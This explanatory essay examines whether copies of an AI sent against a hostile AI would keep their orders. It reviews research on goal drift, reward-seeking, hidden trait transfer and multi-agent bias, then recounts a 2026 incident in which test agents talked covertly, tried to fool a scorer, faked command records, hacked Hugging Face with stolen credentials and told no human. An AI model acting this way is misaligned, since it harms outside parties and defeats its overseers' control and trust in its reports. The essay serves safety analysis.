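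An earlier toy model, in *Physics of RL*, helps explain why. A trick for winning at chess gets stronger only when the AI trains on chess, but a habit of working out what the grader will reward can get stronger on every task. As the number of tasks grows, the general habit can overtake the specialised tricks even if it starts out rare. This requires that the habit gives the AI some advantage, and that practising it on one task helps on others. The toy model also leaves out much of what happens in real training, such as skills that help the AI whether or not it is thinking about reward.

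Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, defines reward-seeking as actively reasoning about what would earn a high reward and acting accordingly. This differs from cheating, since a reward-seeking model might decline to cheat because it expects a grader to catch it. Such a copy could behave well in every test the controller ran, then behave differently on a distant machine where it expected no grader. The hostile system could also supply its own grader, for example by planting a fake scoring program that gave points for attacking the controller.

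The evidence that training produces reward-seeking is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI taught models from different stages of one training run that their grader preferred one thing and their users or developers preferred another. The later models followed the grader's preference more. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an openly documented model, and found no such effect. A controller therefore can't infer from a copy's training alone that it seeks reward.

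### Natural selection or breeding?

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) makes the most general case for expecting bad traits to spread. Hendrycks argues that natural selection acts on any systems that vary and compete, and that AIs will do both. Species that look after themselves usually have an advantage over species that make sacrifices for others, so AIs that pursue their own interests with little regard for people may be better at persisting, whatever their makers intended.

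*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks, uses "selfish" broadly, for traits that expand AIs' influence at people's expense. An AI that helps its makers build smarter but less well understood models counts as selfish, even if it did exactly what its makers asked.

But developers, rather than nature, choose which AI models to keep. People turned wolves into dogs by keeping the tamer ones, and a company can keep the models that accept correction and discard the others. There is some evidence that this works. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, OpenAI added a small amount of training for traits such as truthfulness and corrigibility, and the model improved on 44 of 53 independent tests. Later harmful training also eroded those traits less. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says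 the company tracks signs of misalignment during reinforcement learning and uses them to help decide whether to continue or change a training run.

But Darwin warned, in a passage that Soubki and colleagues quote, that a breeder who selects for one peculiarity "will almost certainly modify unintentionally other parts of the structure". Developers can also select only for what they can observe, and OpenAI acknowledges that nobody can test a model in every possible situation.

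Some unwanted traits survive even when developers know about them and try to remove them. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied a version of Google's Gemini that had been trained on another model's example answers. It was prone to confusion about dates and, in a contrived test, to blackmail. For some small sets of questions, having a different model write the answers removed both traits, but dropping the questions from the training data did not. The traits had apparently passed from one model to the other through examples that looked harmless.

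The reply to Hendrycks is also weaker for copies sent against a hostile AI than for models still in the laboratory. A developer can compare candidate models for months and release only one. Once copies are spreading across infected machines and starting new copies themselves, the controller may not see which ones survive, and the hostile system will strongly influence which ones do.

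## Do AI agents keep the goals they are given?

Even if nobody retrains a copy, it has to keep following its orders throughout a long job while other people and programs try to persuade it not to. Researchers test this by giving an AI agent a goal, pressing it to pursue a different one, and measuring how far it strays from the original goal.

### A fund manager under pressure

Later work builds on the test that Arike and colleagues described in *Technical Report*. They used four models, now several generations old: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Each model managed shares for an invented fund and was told either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. At each step, which represented three months, it received news and a budget, then bought and sold shares. Shares that served one goal worked against the other, so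 the model's trades showed which goal it was following.

The pressure came from emails and news articles. An agent told to cut emissions might read that rival funds were earning more, or that higher profits would help pensioners. No message directly told it to change its goal. While writing the messages, the researchers noticed that appeals to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which AI companies train their models to value, worked better than blunt demands.

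To score an agent, they compared its trades under pressure with its trades in a calm run:

drift = φ(calm) − φ(pressure).

Here φ is the fraction of the available money that the agent invested in stocks serving its assigned goal. If it invested 80% that way in the calm run and 60% under pressure, its drift was 0.2. The researchers counted any negative result as zero and averaged over 20 pairs of runs.

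All four models drifted when their orders only stated the goal. Their scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was to cut emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was to make money. Most of the drift disappeared when the orders also included a few firm sentences that called the goal the agent's "one and only" and told it to ignore the other goal. A controller can therefore prevent some drift by writing clearer orders.

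Firm wording helped less when the job had two stages. In one version, the agent had to maximise profits until the fund reached $5 billion and then switch to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought the right shares after 64 steps, with over 90,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in its context, but it was sometimes slow to sell the old ones. The other models also failed more often by keeping shares they should have sold than by buying the wrong ones. Similarly, a copy that had to take over a machine for one stage of a job might fail to give it up afterwards.

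One possible cause of the drift was that the orders were too far back in the context. The researchers tested this by replacing the profit stage with a single long message that repeated one token, and most of the drift disappeared. They then restored the stage but replaced the agent's past replies with random text. The models that had drifted most in the original test tended to do worst in this one. The result suggests that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, though most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

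The test covers only goals given to an agent in its orders, so it can't show whether goals trained into the weights would change. Each run also ended when its simulation did, and an agent that drifted in one simulation might have behaved perfectly in a new one.

### Taking over another agent's work

Newer models resist this kind of pressure much better. Menon and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They ran the last two both with and without "thinking", in which a model reasons at length before it acts. They scored each agent on its current portfolio, so an agent that corrected its mistakes could return to a score of zero. All these models stayed at or very near zero over 30 steps of pressure.

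The researchers then took the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had been told to maximise profits but had drifted towards green shares, and put it in the context of the newer models. Each model continued the run for ten steps, still under instructions to maximise profits. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini kept drifting, generally further from that goal. The thinking versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

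When the first stage of a two-stage job lasted 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 reliably returned to zero after taking over. Most other models invested new money correctly but kept the green shares they had inherited. Models sometimes did this without a handover too. In one run, Qwen3-235B called two of its old shares severe underperformers, then kept them because it had no explicit order to sell.

This matters whenever one copy takes over another's work. Suppose one of the company's 500 copies has spent two days logging in to machines that aren't on its list. The computer running it fails, and the company starts a new copy from the stored weights and gives it the old log to continue from. The new copy passes the checksum, but its context contains hundreds of examples of ignoring the list.

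Menon's team had the newer models take over from a weaker one, whereas the company's copies would take over from their equals. In another of the team's experiments, which is closer to the company's case, a model spent 15 steps maximising profits before the researchers edited its orders to make it minimise emissions for the next ten. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude consistently kept pursuing profit. The thinking Claude usually switched, and in one run it expressed alarm that it had been doing the opposite of its job. The earlier work in this experiment had followed the old orders, so a habit that protects a goal can also get in the way of correcting it.

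The effect depends on the task. The team also had agents manage the queue in a hospital emergency room. The agents were told to put insured patients first but pressured to put the sickest first. After taking over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had given in to the pressure, every newer model except Qwen3-235B largely returned to the original orders. The researchers ran only five trials of each version, and they suspect that sorting a queue is easier than managing a portfolio.

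A controller can't tell which models are vulnerable to inherited drift just by checking whether they put its orders above everyone else's. When the researchers added a user message that contradicted the orders, both GPT models followed the orders in every run. Qwen3-235B followed them the next most often, although it was among the worst at resisting inherited drift.

The same models kept their goal almost perfectly without the bad record, so the drift they showed with it is goal drift rather than value drift. This distinction may no longer hold once copies start passing the record along.

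Agents on long jobs regularly summarise their context to shorten it, and *Governance Decay* (2026) reports that a summary passed on in place of the full record can silently drop constraints. General prohibitions tend to survive, while rules specific to one job, such as a list of forty machines, tend to disappear. The remedy is to "pin" the constraint so that summarising can't change its exact words. Pinning works only for written rules, and an attacker can defeat it by posing as the controller in a recent message.

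### Orders that conflict with a model's values

Training gives a model values of its own, and these sometimes conflict with its instructions. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, studied such conflicts in three coding agents: GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1. Each agent worked through 12 programming requests under a standing constraint, and the researchers ran every version ten times. In half the versions, comments in the code urged the agent to break the constraint. Some comments were worded like a friendly tip from a colleague and others like a formal legal notice.

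One constraint required the agent to pass on customer records with the personal details left in. Without the comments, GPT-5 mini never broke this constraint. With comments about privacy, GPT-5 mini broke it almost every time, and Haiku also drifted far from it. The researchers then required the agent to anonymise the records, while the comments argued for keeping the details. GPT-5 mini and Haiku almost always obeyed this reversed constraint.

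The results were similar for security. Both models increasingly disobeyed an order to write passwords directly into the code, but rarely disobeyed an order not to. When told to skip a repeated identity check to save time, GPT-5 mini was disobeying in every run by the ninth request, while Haiku hardly ever disobeyed.

Grok was the exception, because under pressure it dropped the anonymisation its orders required. In one case it acknowledged the privacy rule before overriding it. Agents can therefore also abandon values that protect people. Some of the violations that occurred without pressure may have been mistakes, because a second AI checked for deliberate violations and found none in those cases.

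In most of these cases the model's values stayed the same and it stopped following the order, so the results are not evidence of value drift. They do suggest a problem for a copy ordered to attack a hostile system. The attack would involve breaking into computers, reading private files and deleting things, all of which conflict with the values that GPT-5 mini and Haiku upheld. The hostile system could leave a note on an infected machine claiming that the machine holds patient records and that deleting anything would break privacy law. A copy might then abandon a legitimate order to clean the machine.

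The same values could also lead a copy to do more than it is allowed to. The company's lists forbid its copies to touch machine 57, even though that machine is infected. If the hostile system wanted a copy to break this constraint, it could leave a note warning that machine 57 was leaking customers' data, which would give a copy that cares about security a reason to act.

Firmer orders might not solve this. They worked well in Arike's test, but the constraints in the coding test were already emphatic. Its instruction files, about 100 to 300 lines long, repeated the rule and put words such as MUST in capitals. A controller could instead train its hunters to care less about privacy and security, but that would remove some of what restrains them from harming bystanders.

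But nobody in the study ordered an agent to attack anything. The projects were small, and the researchers designed each constraint to force a choice between two values. A model ordered to attack a hostile AI might consider the threat clear enough to justify the attack, or it might refuse from the start, which would at least be easier for the controller to notice.

### Traits hidden in training data

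Copies can also affect each other's weights if a controller trains them on one another's output. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when the output is unrelated to the trait. They give a fuller account in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026).

In the main experiment, the researchers told a "teacher", GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls, and then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything except numbers and basic punctuation. They then trained a fresh copy of the same model, the "student", on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Training on numbers from a teacher with no instructions about owls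 had no such effect.

Harmful traits also passed from teacher to student through lists of numbers. The teacher was a version of GPT-4.1 that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code, as in the experiment by Evans and colleagues. The researchers removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its lists. A student trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers to harmless questions about 10% of the time, compared with under 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. A student trained instead on the misaligned teacher's correct solutions to school maths problems gave such answers about 8% of the time, some of them recommending murder, even though a filter had removed over half of the teacher's solutions.

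The effect depends on a shared starting model. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano did not reliably influence Qwen2.5-7B, or the other way round. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, and an OpenAI developer has said they began from the same weights.

A simple version of the mathematics shows why. Let θ be the weights that teacher and student start with, and suppose that learning to like owls moves the teacher's weights by a small step Δ. The teacher's output on any input then changes by about JΔ, where J is a matrix that records how much each weight affects the output. If the student learns by reducing the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, its first step is proportional to JᵀJΔ. The inner product measures whether this points the same way as the teacher's step:

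Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|² ≥ 0.

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's direction and almost always moves partly along it. This holds whatever the inputs are about. If the student starts from different weights, it has a different J, and the product can be negative.

Copies of one model meet this condition exactly. If the company retrained all 500 copies each night on the work of the best 50, a fault in a few of those 50 could spread to the rest, even if a reviewer had deleted every log line that looked wrong.

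A model doesn't seem to pick up a teacher's preferences just by reading its data. When Cloud and colleagues put the teacher's numbers in a model's context instead of training the model on them, the model's preferences did not shift towards the teacher's. However, *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) cites later work in which hidden cues in prompts spread biases from one agent to another.

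Researchers also dispute how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied it in open models and attributed it to LoRA, a training method that saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of added ones. The effect was strongest when the added set was neither very small nor very large, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on context. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, one student named the wolf 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in training, but only 12.9% of the time with no system prompt. The untrained model named it 8.9% of the time.

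Nief and colleagues could not check the results for GPT models because OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning service. The mathematics does not resolve the dispute either, because it gives only the direction of one tiny training step, not the size of the effect after thousands of steps. If the effect is as fragile as they think, it is less of a danger to a controller who retrains copies in full. But a trait that appears only in contexts resembling the training would also be easy to miss in a test.

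Subliminal learning changes a model's weights, so it is closer to value drift than anything in the trading or coding tests. Cloud and colleagues mostly measured it with short answers to questions, such as what the student model would do as ruler of the world. Such answers do not establish that the student would pursue a new aim through a long job. They also leave open whether further training on harmless data could remove the trait.

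### From one agent to a million

A harmful input can spread between copies without any training. *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulated up to a million agents with different names and personalities, all running on LLaVA-1.5, an early open model that could read images. In each round the agents formed random pairs, and one agent in each pair showed the other a picture from its memory and asked a question about it. The researchers gave a single agent a picture altered to make the model behave harmfully. Within 27 to 31 rounds, almost all of the million agents had the picture and were giving harmful answers. The picture worked on nearly all of them because they shared a model.

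The spread follows the mathematics of an epidemic. Let c be the fraction of agents that carry the picture, β the chance that a carrier passes it to a clean partner when asking the question, and γ the chance that a carrier loses it in a given round. Since only half the agents ask questions in each round,

dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc.

If β is no more than 2γ, the picture eventually dies out. Otherwise the fraction of carriers settles at 1 − 2γ/β. For example, with β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, three-quarters of the agents end up carrying the picture, and γ would have to rise to 0.4 to eliminate it. A larger population delays the spread only slightly. If every carrier passes the picture on and none loses it, infecting a billion agents takes about 14 more rounds than infecting a million.

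A controller could raise γ by clearing the copies' memories more often, or lower β by restricting what they send each other. Either change would make the copies worse at sharing what they had learned about the hostile system. Gu and colleagues left open how to build a practical defence that satisfies the condition. Their agents only chatted in random pairs, and their weights never changed, so clearing the picture from memory would have cured them.

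Later experiments have found that ordinary text can spread a bias too, and that removing its source may not help. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a panel of agents assessed job candidates, and the researchers gave one agent a prejudiced instruction for two rounds. The prejudice spread to the whole panel and remained after they removed the instruction. By then the other agents' contexts presumably contained it too, so a controller would have to reset the whole group, not just the first agent.

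Agents' messages can also make a view seem more widely shared than it is. In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026), a persistently biased minority shifted the opinions of neutral agents. With Llama 3.2, the shift was larger and faster than a classical mathematical model of opinion change predicted. The neutral agents also began to justify their opinions in the minority's language, even where real disagreement remained.

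*Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (2026) found that using different models for different copies is not enough to stop a group from amplifying bias. A group that mixed two models amplified bias more than a group made up of only one of them, but less than a group made up of only the other. When agents worked in sequence, the later ones treated the first agent's reasoning as strong confirmation. The earlier calculation for ten unrelated models assumed that each would fail independently, but models that read one another's messages may not.

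These experiments mostly measured opinions over a few rounds, in tasks such as hiring. None tested whether agents would abandon an order to fight a hostile system, or whether a bias would persist after every agent's context was cleared. OpenAI's 1,200 agents are a more realistic case, because norms spread among them during actual work.

### Agents that learn on the job

A copy fighting a hostile system would have to learn as it went. Many agents already do this by saving lessons from past tasks, writing their own tools or retraining their weights. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) found in *Your Agent May Misevolve* that this learning can weaken an agent's constraints even when nobody is attacking it.

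In one test, an agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds fixing software bugs and keeping notes on strategies that worked. The researchers then asked it for harmful code. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% before it had any notes to 54.4% with the notes in context, although its weights had not changed. The share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The notes came from ordinary programming work, so a controller checking them for bad intentions might have found nothing to delete. Perhaps a long list of ways to complete tasks led the agent to keep completing them rather than refuse, much as the trading agents copied their earlier behaviour.

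Agents can also learn the wrong lesson from success. The researchers wrote 40 histories in which a shortcut, such as giving customers refunds they had not asked for, had earned good feedback. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeated a shortcut that went against the interests of the user or the business. Because the histories were artificial, this figure does not measure how often agents would learn such lessons on their own.

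Tools are another weak point. Agents that wrote their own tools created and reused ones with potential security holes in over 76% of cases, and agents looking for tools online failed to reject malicious ones nearly 93% of the time. A hostile system could plant a useful program for the hunters to find, containing a hidden defect that gave the system access to them.

When models retrained themselves on problems they had invented, their safety scores fell gradually over 200 training steps. An agent that used a computer avoided phishing sites before it retrained itself but clicked on them afterwards. Such changes are lasting, but they look more like forgetting than a new goal, because an agent may click on a phishing link without its goals having changed.

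An agent given the same task but unable to learn might also have failed some of these tests, so a good experiment needs to compare the two. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with pairs of personal assistants running on Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna. The assistants worked with 89 files of emails, calendars, health records and other data about a fictional person. One assistant in each pair could rewrite its instructions, memory procedures or tools in response to feedback, while the other could not. Neither could change its weights. The researchers then stopped the learning and gave both assistants new tasks in which what the first had learned might not apply.

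The learning agents completed 47.2% of the final test tasks, compared with 35.7% for agents that could not learn. They also failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while the others failed none. The researchers had searched for tests that only the learning agents would fail, which largely explains the zero. A fairer comparison includes every version of the tests tried during the search. The learning agents failed 1,105 of those 3,435 attempts (32%), and the others failed 833 (24%). Even this may exaggerate the difference, because the search was designed to find failures caused by learning.

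Typically, an agent took something that was useful in one job and made it a rule for every job. One agent wrote a tool that hid sensitive information only on request, not by default as it should have. Such a change counts as value drift, although nothing suggests the agent had come to want people's secrets exposed. The researchers switched off learning during the safety tests, so their results do not show whether an agent would have corrected the rule after a complaint.

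In a test on Kimi K2.5, a monitor that read the agents' reasoning flagged 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the failures that came from rewritten instructions or memory, but only 55% of those that came from tools, because the reasoning could look harmless when the defect was inside the tool. For example, if one of the company's copies wrote a cleaning program that ignored the list of machines, it could run the program every day without reasoning about breaking the rule.

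## What happened when 1,200 isolated AI agents found one another?

The experiments on drift used invented funds, hospitals and personal files, but in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing strayed from their instructions on real computers. They found a way to message each other, which OpenAI had not allowed, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not sent them to fight anything, and there was no hostile system. But nearly all of them were instances of one model, working at the same time under the same constraint, so the incident is the closest real test so far of how large numbers of copies behave together.

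The fullest account comes from three investigators who spent six days at OpenAI: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR published their report on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own.

### A test that many agents could not pass

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill with 898 tasks. Each task gives an agent a piece of software and a known weakness in it. The agent has to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, and submit it as proof. The instructions told the agents to use only the specified weakness and warned that they would fail if they used any other method.

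ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30–40% of its programs are impossible to break into through the specified weakness. They did not intend this, but it is often hard to tell in advance whether an attacker can use a given weakness. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that there were 198 tasks that none of the company's models had ever solved.

From 7 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on the test, each in its own closed environment, and gave some of them enough computing budget to run for days. It left out many of its product safeguards to measure everything the models could do. About 95% of the agents in the later attack ran on an internal research model, and about 5% on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company had trained the internal model to be persistent and to collaborate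 with other agents, among other things, and never intended to release it.

The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they could download software packages from a shared store, and whatever one agent left there, others could see. In May, during training, an agent had left a note in the store asking for a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, until the store was serving as a message board. A security alert led OpenAI staff to the board on 27 June, but they advised that the test then running did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' traffic crashed the store. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were exchanging messages again within a day.

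### Five days in July

Late on 8 July, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task, concluded that the task was impossible and posted a request for ideas. That post started the main message board. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to cheat by calculating the flag for any task without breaking into anything. But some of them had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would also read the record of each agent's work and reject any flag obtained by the wrong method. The agents did nearly everything that followed to fool this scorer. OpenAI was not running that check, so an agent could have got a perfect score by submitting the calculated flag.

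They tried to swap the programs they had to break into for easier ones, falsify the records of their work, and interfere with the scoring itself. These efforts led to the attack on Hugging Face, where agents hoped to find information about how the scorer worked. On 10 July, the agent 38148c found some Hugging Face users' credentials publicly visible online, checked that they worked and shared them with the other agents. Early the next morning, it found a way to extract private data from Hugging Face's servers. The share of the board's agents taking part in the attack then rose rapidly from about 20% to over 90%. Over the next two days, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

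At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents, including the most important coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. METR does not know why, but suspects that some outside process shut them down. OpenAI did not knowingly stop the agents. On 13 July, Hugging Face locked out the agents that were still running.

Meanwhile, agents were breaking into OpenAI's own research systems, and an alert about this on 19 July led the company to discover everything else the agents had been doing. That day, agents running on a different internal model had regained administrator access using keys that earlier agents had left in the store. A controller who stops every copy and locks away its weights therefore also has to find whatever the copies left behind.

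### Handovers and orders

About ten hours after the board began, a second agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder but a much larger computing budget. The founder compressed its notes into a file and posted them so the newcomer could take over the research. In its reasoning, the newcomer called the founder its predecessor. It skipped the work the notes listed as done and became the board's main coordinator.

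In their trading experiments, Menon and colleagues gave a new model the record of one that had drifted. In July, the agents arranged the handover themselves, and the founder passed on a project that OpenAI had not assigned to either of them.

The coordinator, which nobody had appointed, sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. The agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work that traced back to the coordinator. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) calls the result a "sprawling hierarchy", but the hierarchy was loose. Other agents led the attack on Hugging Face, and some ignored requests to pause or overwrote one another's work.

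The agents also developed rules for shared resources, which included owners and words such as HOLD, STOP and VETO. One team had agreed that only one member would write to a shared file store. When a file disappeared from the store and that member did not answer, another agent looked up how a teammate had handled a similar case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The member who had not answered later thanked the agent. In another case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and then went ahead.

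On 13 July, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically after one agent accidentally posted under another's name. By the end of the day, at least 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages. The signatures could show that two messages came from the same agent, but not that the agent had any right to give orders. A controller's signature on a stop order can also show that right, because the copies know from the start whose key to trust.

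Agents sometimes treated the board as if it had OpenAI's authority. In one case that OpenAI describes, an agent was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but paused because its instructions covered only the program in its task. Another agent then posted the word GO with a six-minute deadline. The first agent wrote in its reasoning, "GO authorization arrived!", and carried on, although the sender had no more authority than it did. Another agent noted that the board had not forbidden the use of some stolen cloud credentials, and concluded that it was free to see what they gave access to.

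In these cases, the advice came from agents trying to beat the same test. But anyone able to write to the board, including a hostile system that got in, could have posted GO under any name.

### Giving up a task for the group

Some experiments could leave an agent unable to complete its own task. For example, to learn what would happen if a target program crashed, an agent had to crash its own, and it could not restore the program if the experiment failed. The coordinator assigned some long-running agents to recruit others for such experiments from among those with little budget left.

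One recruit, KAM1196A, agreed to crash its target and then tried to put off doing so for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that KAM1196A had no score left to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others. KAM1196A wrote that its "gut" was against throwing away its remaining budget, but that "continuity and fairness says go". It apparently went ahead, although METR could not confirm this.

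The argument that a volunteer had nothing to lose came from the agents' mistake about the scorer. An agent that had already seen its calculated flag believed that the scorer would reject it whatever it did next. The agents called this being "poisoned", and many of the volunteers thought they were. One with a very large budget left wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Agents with more to lose could be less willing to take risks for the others. One agent was the first to propose leaving behind a script that would report on the scorer after its own run had ended. It set up such a script but deleted it minutes before submitting, because it considered the risk to its score too high.

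Still, agents freely shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and METR did not notice any agent trying to benefit from others' work without contributing. A few agents made explicit trades, but these were a very small part of the traffic. Copies that behaved like this would be useful against a hostile system as long as the group was doing what its controller wanted.

### What the agents gave as their reasons

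METR had AI agents sort the reasons that 100 agents gave in their reasoning for joining the attack. All 100 joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July. An agent could give several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Credentials or infrastructure that agents could share | 66 |
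| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

About 60 of the agents joined the attack mainly to understand the scorer or get its code, and about 30 mainly to find solutions or other agents' records. The investigators did not have time to check in detail how these reasons were sorted. Taken at face value, the results suggest that most agents still hoped to pass their own test, and that relatively few joined mainly out of loyalty to the group. But many had no clear idea how the attack would help them, and hoped to come across something useful and share it.

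The agents knew that the attack was not part of their task. In a smaller sample of transcripts, METR found that they often described what they or others were doing as unintended, and found no agent that had concluded the attack was allowed. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

METR found one agent that refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. OpenAI quotes others that withdrew, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". Most of the agents ran on the internal model, so those that refused probably had the same weights as many of those that attacked. Different messages in their contexts, or chance, may explain why they acted differently.

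Some agents kept attacking but limited what they would do. One continued to use stolen credentials but would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. Another realised that it could send email from a system the agents had broken into, and asked the board for consent to write to the owner of a private dataset and request access. Agent 38148c, which had found the credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's servers, vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the agent that had proposed it dropped it.

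None of the agents alerted a human. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six in which an agent considered it. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others that they had no way to do it, although they did not look for one. Lack of means is a weak explanation, since the agents had already gained access to the internet and another company's servers. OpenAI therefore got no warning about the attack from the agents that refused to join it.

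### How reliable is the investigation?

The counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable. To check for missing transcripts, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had sent them. They matched 99 to an agent in their set.

The evidence about motives is weaker. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, did most of the analysis, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent gave malicious code an innocent label, and Sol's summary did not make clear that the label was deceptive. The investigators did not notice Sol lying, but METR could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately.

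At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, showed an agent running one command when it had actually run another. All the cases METR found were small tests of the technique, and the agents wanted to use it to fool the scorer, not people. But a person checking on the agents would have read the same transcripts and could have been misled too.

OpenAI also limited what the investigators could study and publish. They mostly covered 7 to 13 July, and had agreed not to examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. They had no access to the internal model, so they could not rerun it without the message board, or with only solvable tasks, to see what changed. OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public, and it allowed only 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators had to paraphrase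 the others. They say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the report.

Commenters on the LessWrong forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, criticised these terms. One objected that the team was too small and the scope too narrow, since agents had also taken over parts of OpenAI's own systems outside the period studied. Another argued that nobody should call a report independent if the company could edit it and then decide whether to invite the investigators back. This commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an accident. METR acknowledges part of this problem. Its work depends on good relations with AI companies, and it made some decisions about wording and redaction partly to avoid discouraging them from inviting investigators, though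 it stands by its conclusions.

In OpenAI's defence, it invited the investigators back twice, and on the last visit it gave them a much larger set of about 1,200 transcripts. This changed the findings, because the earlier set covered only about 30% of the activity related to the attack, and the investigators discovered the faked commands only on the last visit. The criticism is most serious when it concerns why the agents behaved as they did, because OpenAI is the only source for what happened in training.

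### Changed values, zeal, training or pressure?

In July, before either report came out, one person quoted in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) asked whether the "top-level agent" had known about the hacking, or whether there had been some "value drift" between it and its sub-agents. There turned out to be no top-level agent, because OpenAI had started the agents separately, but the agents' values could still have drifted.

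There is some evidence that the agents' values drifted. OpenAI found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to collect access and credentials for the group. One wrote in its reasoning that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". If these agents had come to value access for its own sake, that would be value drift.

The coordinator's behaviour suggests otherwise. It sent other agents to look for a way through Hugging Face's network to the computers that ran the test. When they found none, it seemed to stop pursuing the attack, whereas an agent seeking access for its own sake would have had reason to continue. This is weak evidence, because the coordinator's transcript ends soon afterwards and it may have run out of budget. Nobody gave any of these agents a clean context and a new job, so there is no way to tell whether a change in their aims would have lasted.

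Zeal for the test explains more. Although only 22% of the tasks were ones that OpenAI's models had never solved, these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

Agents that could pass using the approved method mostly stayed away from the board, perhaps partly because they finished sooner and had less time to find it. OpenAI also found that agents that reasoned more were more likely to join.

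One LessWrong commenter blamed ExploitGym for setting so many impossible tasks and wanted OpenAI to retire it. Retiring it would not help a controller fighting a hostile system, because some machines would be impossible to clean by permitted means, and nobody would know in advance which ones.

But the agents were eager to get a passing score rather than to do the task as OpenAI understood it. OpenAI wanted to know whether they could exploit a particular weakness, and in many tasks they could not. Its review of a training run that contributed to the internal model found that cheating and probing of computer systems became more common as training went on, and that training sometimes rewarded this behavior. One agent that had to recreate a hidden program broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it, and received a high reward. The July agents may therefore have shared a fault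 from the start.

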